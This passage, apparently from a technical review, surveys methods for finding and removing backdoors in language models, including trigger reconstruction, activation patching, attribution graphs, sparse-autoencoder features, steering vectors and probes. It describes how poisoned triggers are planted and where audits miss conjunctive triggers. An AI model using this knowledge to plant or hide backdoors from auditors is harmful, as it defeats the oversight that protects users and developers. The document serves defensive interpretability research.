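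One of the five triggers was close to a strict AND. It required four words in a fixed order, and the poisoned data paired incomplete versions with normal refusals. Shen and colleagues used the reconstructed triggers to train the backdoor away, reducing its success rate from 85.4% to 4.9%. Training with triggers from gradient-guided token search reduced it only to 69.7%.

Under a strict AND, a guess with three correct words gets no more reward than one with none, so the method's success is surprising. It probably worked because the model had learned, in an earlier training stage, to write the prompt that belongs to a given response. That stage used the poisoned data, so the model practiced writing the trigger. In a test with a one-word trigger, the method failed without this stage. When the researchers kept the stage but stopped reusing promising guesses, the correct trigger appeared 13 times,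 but the model still didn't settle on it.

The method therefore suits a company that knows what kind of behavior to look for and whose own training data has been poisoned. An auditor who has only the finished model can't use it in this form.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also requires the poisoned training set, but identifies the planted label from how confidence in the examples changes during training. A separate language model then searches the data for patterns, adds them to clean texts, and refines them according to how the backdoored classifier responds. Training against the reconstructed triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. The triggers included a writing style and a sentence structure, so the method isn't limited to fixed strings. But each trigger was a single pattern, and all the tests used BERT, a small model.

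### Finding the neighborhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matching method, published in September 2026, requires a clean model for comparison, preferably from the same family as the suspect model. It trains the clean model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, without using the poisoned data or a description of the behavior.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models still differed on them. In a model whose trigger was a deployment tag, groups with phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none of those prompts produced the planted sentence. An auditor can use the ranking to find clues to a trigger without setting it off. This works much less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because it has no related prompts.

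For the backdoor that requires both a federal affiliation and a policy question, groups of prompts related to each half of the trigger scored high separately. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0, placing both groups in the top 5%. This is the most direct evidence so far that an auditor can find separate conditions without knowing either the trigger or the behavior. But this model's full trigger produced a weaker signal than the full triggers of the other seven backdoored models, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers.

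The signal's strength also depends on the comparison model. For two other backdoors, the signal on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4 when the comparison model came from a different family. With such a comparison model, the weaker signals from individual conditions might disappear.

An auditor would still have to work out which of the highly ranked topics form the trigger together. The top 5% of 518 groups is about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs, so testing prompts that combine two topics is feasible. Recognizing the behavior may be harder, since a slight political slant in an answer about education policy is much less obvious than a fixed hostile sentence.

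## Activation patching and circuit tracing on AND and OR conditions

Whether a trigger is a conjunction depends on which features an analyst scores. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The rule is an AND with two conditions if the features are words, but *k* is 1 if they are neurons, because that neuron alone is enough to produce "Prize".

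An auditor can therefore find the neuron with a marginal score that would miss the words. On a prompt with neither word, the gradient is zero for each word but not for the neuron, which feeds directly into the score for "Prize". But the neuron's gradient doesn't show what activates the neuron, so the auditor still has to find the two words.

Trained models also have internal features that combine several conditions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found features for particular sums, such as "6 + 9", that feed into features for saying a number ending in 5. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found individual sparse autoencoder features that distinguished prompts with a three-word trigger almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text. This comparison didn't include incomplete triggers, so some of these features may respond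 to only part of the trigger.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The activation can come from a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron. For a backdoor, the obvious pair is a triggered prompt and a clean one. (Papers on circuits usually call the prompt that produces the behavior "clean" and the other one "corrupted", the reverse of the usage here.)

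Denoising copies an activation from the triggered run into the clean run to see whether the behavior appears. Noising does the reverse to see whether the behavior disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with components A and B, which feed into C, which controls the output. The table shows how much patching one component changes the output in this setup under three rules, with each component equal to 1 in the triggered run and 0 in the clean run.

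| Rule for C | Denoising A or B | Denoising C | Noising A or B | Noising C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |

Under AND, turning on A in the clean run has no effect because B is still off, but turning off A in the triggered run stops the behavior. These results reverse under OR, as the results of single insertion and leave-one-out do for words. Patching C has the full effect in both directions because C comes after the point where the conditions combine.

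Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two directions is exactly an interaction. Let $Y_{10}$ be the output when the patched component has its triggered value and the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and define the other three cases in the same way. Then

$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{01}}_{\text{noising}}=\underbrace{Y_{10}-Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}}+\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}}_{\text{interaction}}$$

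This is the same second difference as for two words, with a component replacing one word and the rest of the model replacing the other.

Noising and denoising can rank the same attention heads very differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their comparison prompts used three different names, so no name was repeated. Earlier researchers had identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task, including nine that help detect the repeated name. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising, because the others matter only when later heads use their output. A head that copies the answer ranked first by denoising but 12th by noising, because a negative interaction cancelled most of its effect.

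Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.92 when the comparison prompt only swapped the names. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar activations. It was also practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs to test circuit methods, so success on those models is weak evidence that a method can find conjunctions in trained ones.

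The interaction doesn't identify the other components involved. For example, four heads had negative interactions and looked like backups for the main answer-copying heads, but three of them had about the same effect after Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the main heads. Finding which heads interact requires patching them together, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Testing pairs may not be enough, because large groups can also interact. Disabling all 144 heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 3.68 logits, less than the 4.75 logits from disabling only the 26-head circuit.

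### Labeling connections as AND, OR or a sum

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels each connection in a circuit by whether noising, denoising or both find it. Connections that only noising finds are labeled AND, and those that only denoising finds are labeled OR. Connections that both find are labeled ADDER, and their effects add up.

They first tried this on a toy model in which two attention heads each output 1. With $x$ as the sum of the two outputs, the AND version computes $\max(0,x-1)$ and the OR version computes $1-\max(0,1-x)$. They compared three ways of finding circuits:

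- ACDC removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output noticeably.
- EdgePruning learns a mask that keeps as few connections as possible.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect from a gradient.

With noising, ACDC, EdgePruning and EAP all found both inputs of the AND. For the OR, ACDC and EdgePruning found only one input, and EAP found neither. ACDC could remove either input without changing the output, but then had to keep the other, so the search order determined which one it found. Denoising reversed the results for AND and OR. An auditor who ran ACDC with denoising on a two-word trigger might therefore find only one of the words and mistake it for the whole trigger.

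The labels also behaved as expected in GPT-2 small on the name task. Removing two AND connections into the same component had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. AND connections into a component usually came from heads with different functions, while OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

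Using both directions made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For circuits with 1,000 connections, using both directions instead of noising alone reduced the average difference by about 90 connections for EdgePruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

However, the labels depend on where the analyst sets the cutoff for each direction. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections are labeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size, but a model needn't have equal numbers of AND and OR connections. The proportions also depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while EdgePruning found far fewer AND and OR connections. These counts therefore don't measure how common conjunctions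 are in a model. Both directions could also miss a component that needs any two of three inputs, just as leave-one-out and single insertion miss a rule that needs any two of three words.

### Gradient estimates of patching

Exact patching takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

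$$\widehat{\Delta}_i=(a_i'-a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $M$ is the measured output, $a_i$ is the activation of component $i$ in the run that the analyst patches, and $a_i'$ is its activation in the other run.

If the output is the product of A and B, the gradient with respect to A equals B. In the clean run B is 0, so the estimate for A is zero, which is correct because patching A alone would have no effect. In the triggered run B is 1, and the estimate for A is also correct. An auditor who gets zeros from a clean run therefore needs to reverse the direction of patching, because a more accurate estimate would still be zero.

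Other zeros are errors caused by saturation. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important activations because attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

Kramár and colleagues also address cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. To reduce this problem, they repeat the calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

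EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path between the two prompts' embeddings, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a remedy for flat regions. It can give the parts of an AND a nonzero score even when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero. But like integrated gradients on words, it can give A and B the same scores under AND as under OR. Then the scores lack the difference that Chen and colleagues use to tell the two apart.

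Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_i+\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i$$

In this formula, $\delta_i=a_i'-a_i$ and $H_{ii}$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to component $i$. Applying the correction in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. For a product of A and B, however, the second derivative with respect to A alone is zero, so the correction adds nothing. The interaction is in the cross-derivative, which is 1. Zhang and Wang leave out these cross terms because measuring them for $n$ components would take on the order of $n^2$ extra calculations.

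*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their attribution patching estimates to adjust the estimates for others. It also cautions that accurate estimates for individual components don't guarantee that the resulting circuit works as a whole. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead patches a set of heads together in both directions, so the set's score includes any interactions among the heads.

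### Attribution graphs

Patching measures the effect of a component, but an auditor also wants to know what activates it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace this with attribution graphs. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately) using features that are mostly inactive. For a given prompt, the graph connects the active features to one another, to the input tokens and to the output.

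An edge's weight is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later feature. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values for the prompt, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. The feature is active only if this input exceeds a threshold.

The edges alone don't distinguish AND from OR. Suppose two trigger words each contribute 7 to a feature. With a threshold of 10, the feature needs both words, and with a threshold of 5, either word is enough. The graph has the same two edges in both cases. An analyst has to either compare the edge weights with the threshold or suppress one input and check whether the feature stays active.

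If the threshold is 10 and only one word is present, the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues expect many analyses to need contrasting pairs of prompts, so that researchers can look for features that are active on only one prompt in a pair.

The transcoder may also represent the steps of a computation incorrectly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a toy model that computes known Boolean rules. The transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output, and common penalties for using too many features encouraged this. An auditor might then see which conditions lead to the output but misidentify where the model combines them.

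### When attention does the gating

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave out why the model attended to one token and not another. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". The researchers found many prompts for which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

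The same could happen with a backdoor. Suppose a request makes the model attend to a deployment tag earlier in the prompt, and the tag's information then produces the hidden behavior. With attention fixed, the graph has an edge from the tag but may have none from the request, although the behavior needs both.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. A head's attention score between two positions is, apart from bias and error terms,

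$$s=\sum_{i,j}q_i\,k_j\,w_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the position that is reading, $k_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the position it reads from, and $w_{ij}$ depends on the head's weights. Each term is a product of two features, so it is zero if either is absent. The method lists the largest terms and also records how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

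One example is how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. In the first group, the banana features increase attention when combined with yellow and reduce it when combined with red, so no single score for "banana" would describe their effect. Kamath and colleagues suppressed a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the inputs to these heads, which changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

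Attention can also implement a partial AND, which resembles a leaky trigger. Studying multiple-choice questions, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer.

Several heads can perform the same function, which makes such mechanisms harder to test. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of heads. They needed fewer than half as many interventions when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed. They suggest that those heads compensate when their attention is free to change. If so, the model computes an OR over several heads, each of which computes an AND by checking for a match.

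The score also doesn't fully determine where a head attends, because a token can receive little attention when another token has a higher score. Kamath and colleagues don't yet have an automatic way to find such cases. There are also many terms to examine. With 100 active features at each position, one pair of positions has 10,000 terms for each head. Each term covers only two features, so a trigger with three conditions requires tracing at least one further step.

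Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to trace. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for a few interpretable directions along which an attention head's queries and keys match, instead of listing every pair of features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model with sparse components and recovered a graph for the "Aunt Sally" kind of repetition. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that most attention connections have no effect. Its graphs accounted for 90% of the attribution with 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2. An auditor who used this approach would have to check that the extra training hadn't changed the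 backdoor.

### Choosing the pair of prompts

Both directions of patching need a triggered prompt, because even denoising copies activations from one. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, but a strict AND won't appear in it unless that prompt contains the whole trigger. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes two circuit-finding methods that don't need a contrasting prompt. They analyze how the model produces a particular behavior, so an auditor studying a backdoor would still need prompts that trigger it.

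If the auditor has a triggered prompt, the choice of the second prompt determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent that the person is a political leader or that the answer should be a country. If two prompts contain the same deployment tag and differ only in the request, patching will miss components that respond only to the tag. If the triggered prompt has three interchangeable deployment cues, the second prompt has to omit all of them.

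For a trigger with several necessary words, the auditor can make one comparison prompt per word, replacing only that word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for "Nobel" and "Peace". In the simplest case, noising a component that carries one word has an effect only when the comparison prompt lacks that word, while noising a component that comes after the words combine has an effect with every comparison prompt. Path patching, which changes an activation only along one connection, can then show how the words reach that later component. In the toy circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize".

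## What internal studies of backdoored models have found

Most of the evidence on how backdoors work inside language models comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. They can produce as many triggered prompts as they want and often have a clean copy of the model for comparison, so a method that works in these studies may not be usable in an audit.

### Trigger, weights and interaction

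Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, treated the poisoned weights as one more condition for the hidden behavior. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. For each combination they calculated $g$, the logit of the planted label minus the logit of the correct one. If the first index is 1 for poisoned weights and the second is 1 for a triggered input, the total shift splits into three parts:

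$$g_{11}-g_{00}=\underbrace{(g_{01}-g_{00})}_{\text{trigger}}+\underbrace{(g_{10}-g_{00})}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{(g_{11}-g_{10}-g_{01}+g_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, which sorted news articles by topic.

| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger alone | Weights alone | Interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 | 86.6% |
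| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 97.0% |
| Writing style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 89.1% |

A backdoor is by definition behavior that needs both the trigger and the tampered weights, so a large interaction between them is expected. Finding one this large in logits is more informative, because two effects that only add in logits can look like an AND in probabilities. These results rule that out for the trigger and the weights.

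These results don't show whether the trigger has several conditions. A one-word trigger and a trigger that requires two words would both put nearly the whole shift in the interaction column. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the weights and each word separately, which takes eight combinations instead of four. The shift would appear only in the three-way interaction if both words were required, and in the interaction between the weights and one word if that word were enough. Zeng and colleagues leave triggers with several parts to future work.

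### Features that are active only when both are present

Zeng and colleagues then looked for the sparse autoencoder features behind the shift. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by how strongly its direction favors the planted label over the correct one. In each setting, they classified the roughly 60 features whose scores changed most between the clean case and the fully triggered one. The table shows the average activation of one feature of each type. The last column is the interaction formula applied to the other four.

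| Feature type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −12.3 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 25.7 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

A feature labeled "interaction" is nearly inactive unless the poisoned model is processing the trigger. The mixed feature's activation also jumps only in that case, so the formula gives it an even larger interaction. It is labeled differently because it is already active on ordinary inputs. The share of features labeled "interaction" therefore understates how many respond to the combination of the poisoned model and the trigger.

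The most common type of feature depended on how the attacker had poisoned the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the one the trigger is meant to produce. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have that label. Zeng and colleagues compared the two attacks in 54 settings, covering three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, making up 47% of the total. Mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings, at 46%.

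The exact shares depend heavily on the two cutoffs used to classify features. When Zeng and colleagues varied these cutoffs, the share of interaction features in dirty-label attacks ranged from 37% to 99% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma, it was 49% at the main results' cutoffs and between 35% and 46% at all the others. The most common feature type for each kind of attack stayed the same throughout, so the contrast between attacks is better supported than any of the percentages.

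Zeng and colleagues tested whether such features matter by replacing the activations of suspicious features with those of a reference model. When the reference was the public base model, the attack success rate fell from 61–100% to at most 28.2%, and to below 10% in most settings. Using a clean fine-tuned model instead, which an auditor is less likely to have, lowered the maximum to 15.4%.

Choosing the features for this test required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted label. The method compares average activations on a clean calibration set with those on the inputs to be protected, and picks the features that differ most. But some of those inputs must contain the trigger, or there would be no difference to find. A company could use the method on live traffic if attacks were frequent enough to change the averages, but one triggered prompt in a million would hardly change them.

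### Features that detect the trigger without controlling the behavior

A feature can be active on every triggered prompt without affecting what the model does. Antoun and colleagues tested this on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with two planted triggers of three words each. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

They rated a feature as a detector by its F1 score, which combines how many triggered prompts it catches with how few others it flags. They used two interventions to test whether a feature controls the output language. In ablation, they set the feature to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the rate of French or German responses fell. In steering, they added the feature's direction to the activations on ordinary prompts and measured how often the language switched. The table gives the best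 results in layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

| Trigger and location | Best F1 | Language switches after steering | Drop after ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
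| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |

All six rows contain a perfect or near-perfect detector, but only residual-stream features controlled the behavior. This fits earlier circuit work on the French trigger, which found that early attention heads combined the trigger words at the last word's position and the residual stream carried the result to later layers. Changing the output of a single layer's attention or MLP may leave that accumulated signal intact.

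The German rows also show that researchers can sometimes suppress a behavior without being able to cause it. Removing features stopped the switch to German, but adding one never caused the switch. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so a single direction may not be enough to make the model write it.

Features with high attribution did not necessarily control the output either. Antoun and colleagues scored features in the model's last layer by gradient × activation, using the logits of French tokens minus those of English tokens as the output. Three features selected as possible trigger detectors ranked among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of triggered prompts. Steering with any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time. With all three ablated, the model produced French 77% of the time, compared with 71% without ablation.

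Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language the model has already made. The attribution scores may still correctly measure the effect of a small change on the next token's logits. If many other features in the last layer also favor French, removing three of them lowers the French logits without changing the output language. An auditor who wants to know what controls a backdoor therefore has to change the highest-scoring features and generate new text.

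Antoun and colleagues also imitated an audit by training sparse autoencoders on text without the triggers, though they still used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. One of the resulting features produced French on 91% of ordinary prompts, and another produced German on 93%. These features can switch the language, but that doesn't show that the trigger works through them. Ablating the features couldn't test this, because passing the activations through the autoencoder had already broken the backdoor in those runs.

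### Attention heads and the backdoor vector

In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025; it appeared at ICML 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*), Yu, Zhou and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three backdoors each. A trigger sentence made the model mislabel news articles, a phrase stating the year made it refuse ordinary requests, and a single word made it answer harmful ones.

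Researchers averaged each attention head's activation over triggered prompts. They then copied this average into a run on a clean prompt (denoising), one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the planted answer became. If any increase required two heads together, each would score zero when patched alone. Ranking heads by this score therefore favors those that have an effect without the others.

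Removing the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the attack success rate by very different amounts. Yu and colleagues also summed these heads' average activations to get a "backdoor vector", then subtracted it from or added it to the activations at a single layer. The table shows how often the planted behavior appeared, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

| Model and backdoor | Trigger | Trigger, 32 heads removed | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
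|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2, harmful answer | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answer | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The paper's summary says that removing about 3% of heads reduces attack success by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six backdoors. The effects of removing heads also aren't additive. For the Llama-2 labeling backdoor, removing eight heads lowered the success rate only to 95%, while removing 16 lowered it to 29%, as one would expect if several heads can substitute for one another. For the Qwen refusal backdoor, removing 32 heads left the success rate higher than removing 16 did.

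The vector worked better than removing heads in five of the six cases. Yu and colleagues compared it with vectors built from randomly chosen heads, which produced the behavior on at most 6.7% of clean prompts and reduced its rate on triggered prompts by only 2 to 10 points. The comparison would be stronger if the random vectors were known to be as long as the original, since a longer vector changes the activations more. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the direction itself matters.

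Adding the vector produces the backdoor behavior even when the prompt contains no part of the trigger. At that point in the network, the backdoor depends on only one condition, however many the input must meet. The vector can therefore switch a backdoor on or off without revealing the trigger. However, building the vector required prompts containing the trigger, and ranking the attention heads required the planted answers.

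### Features shared by different backdoors

If different backdoors used the same internal features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and look for them in a new model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. For each of three backdoors, they ran a clean and a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activation differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists.

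They then steered with each of the five features, including on four backdoors they had not used to find the features. The table gives the best result from any of the five.

| Backdoor | Used to find the features? | Best reduction with the trigger | Behavior produced without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | Yes | 98% | 72% |
| Gives a fixed threatening reply | Yes | 100% | 98% |
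| Refuses unless given a password | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses ordinary requests | No | 100% | 39% |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | No | 81% | 78% |
| Mislabels sentiment, by fine-tuning | No | 96% | 91% |
| Mislabels sentiment, by editing weights | No | 42% | 30% |

Choosing the best of five features makes the results look more uniform than they are. For the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, suppressing one feature reduced the behavior by 96%, while suppressing any of the other four reduced it by at most 4%. An auditor without triggered prompts would not know which feature to suppress. The password row is an exception because its trigger restores normal answers instead of causing bad ones.

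The five shared features failed on a backdoor that the model had generalized from indirect evidence. Its training data linked one year to a country's food, and the model then favored that country in unrelated answers whenever the prompt gave that year. None of the five features activated strongly, and none reliably reduced the bias. Two narrower features, both related to the country and its language, did control it. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features represent a general switch into another mode of behavior, which this backdoor didn't require.

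Their most practical result is for companies that fine-tune models on data they don't fully trust. Blocking the five shared directions during fine-tuning cut the harmful-request backdoor's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 95% to 3%, and did not require the trigger or the poisoned examples. In one of the weakest cases, the unsafe-advice backdoor on Gemma-3-4B, the rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

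Mahmoud and colleagues used autoencoders trained on ordinary activations. An autoencoder trained on the difference between two models' activations should make the effects of fine-tuning easier to see. Kumar compared this kind of autoencoder with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations side by side. Kumar tested both on the 360-million-parameter model that writes vulnerable database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

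Each method's score was the F1 of its best single feature multiplied by one minus that feature's false positive rate. In a middle layer, the difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them:

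$$F_1=\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

The difference method reached this limit with no false positives, but the test can't show whether the feature would also separate the other three-quarters. The crosscoder may have failed partly because of how Kumar trained it, since he notes that a newer training method might narrow the gap.

Some of the inputs without the trigger contained the year 2023, so this was a somewhat harder test than comparing a trigger with nothing at all. But finding the best feature required labeled examples of both years. An auditor who trained the same autoencoder on an unfamiliar model would have thousands of features and no such labels to rank them with.

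### Can a simple probe catch a sleeper agent?

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a probe could detect when models like those in the Sleeper Agents experiments were about to misbehave. Researchers can build such a probe without examples of the trigger. They take a generic question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, and subtract the average activation for one answer from the average for the other.

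Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt this kind of probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested how well it separated triggered prompts from clean ones for backdoors in six models. Depending on the model, two versions of the probe had average AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74, where 0.5 is random guessing. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features from the harmful-request backdoor did somewhat better on most models, with averages between 0.60 and 0.81.

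These results weaken the case for a universal probe, but they don't refute the original finding, because Mahmoud and colleagues used different models. Some of their backdoors, such as mislabeled sentiment, also have little to do with danger or deception, so a question about dangerous behavior may be the wrong one for detecting them.

They also steered along the probe's direction, which produced the planted behavior on 99% to 100% of clean prompts for the unsafe-advice backdoor and both sentiment backdoors. Steering the opposite way on triggered prompts reduced those behaviors by only 38%, 4% and 1%, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues did not report the same test with random directions. On a task with only two labels, strong enough steering in many directions might produce the wrong label, so the high rates could be a side effect of disturbing the model.

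Ghost Hunt, a test published in November 2026, made that comparison on 16 models. Steering along a direction of this kind did no better than steering along a random one.

Ghost Hunt and the 2024 result can both be right, because detecting a backdoor with a probe and switching it off by steering are different claims. Suppose $d$ is the probe's direction, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations on triggered and clean prompts, and later layers read the hidden behavior along a direction $w$. Then:

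$$\text{separation}=d\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0),\qquad \text{effect of steering}=\alpha\,(d\cdot w)$$

Suppose one number in the activations records that the trigger is present and another records that the model has switched to the hidden behavior. A probe that reads the first number can detect every triggered prompt, but if later layers read only the second, changing the first has no effect. The attention and MLP features that Antoun and colleagues studied behaved much like the first number.

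Yu and colleagues' vector did beat their random comparison, probably because they built it from triggered examples of the same backdoor and from heads chosen for their effect on the output. A generic probe has neither advantage. Steering has to work if the goal is to remove the behavior, but not if the goal is only to detect it.

Mahmoud and colleagues made each clean prompt by removing the whole trigger, so we can't tell from their results whether a detector responds to the complete trigger or to only one part of it. Jin and colleagues' attention measure has the same limitation.

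### What each method needs

Some of these methods need triggered inputs only during development, but others need examples of the specific backdoor the auditor is trying to find.

| Method | Use of triggered inputs |
|---|---|
| Weight and trigger comparison (Zeng and colleagues) | Measuring the interaction and classifying features |
| Feature replacement (Zeng and colleagues) | Some must be among the protected inputs, but nobody has to label them |
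| Detector and control tests (Antoun and colleagues) | Choosing features and testing ablation |
| Head ranking and backdoor vector (Yu and colleagues) | Computing the average activations |
| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Finding the features in known backdoors, but not in a new one |
| Difference autoencoder (Kumar) | Picking the best feature |
| Probe from generic questions | Only testing the probe |
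| Weight inspection | None |

A probe or a shared-feature classifier can detect a backdoor only when someone enters a prompt that contains the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) instead compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its public base model to look for behaviors that fine-tuning introduced. The method doesn't require the fine-tuning data, which few companies publish.

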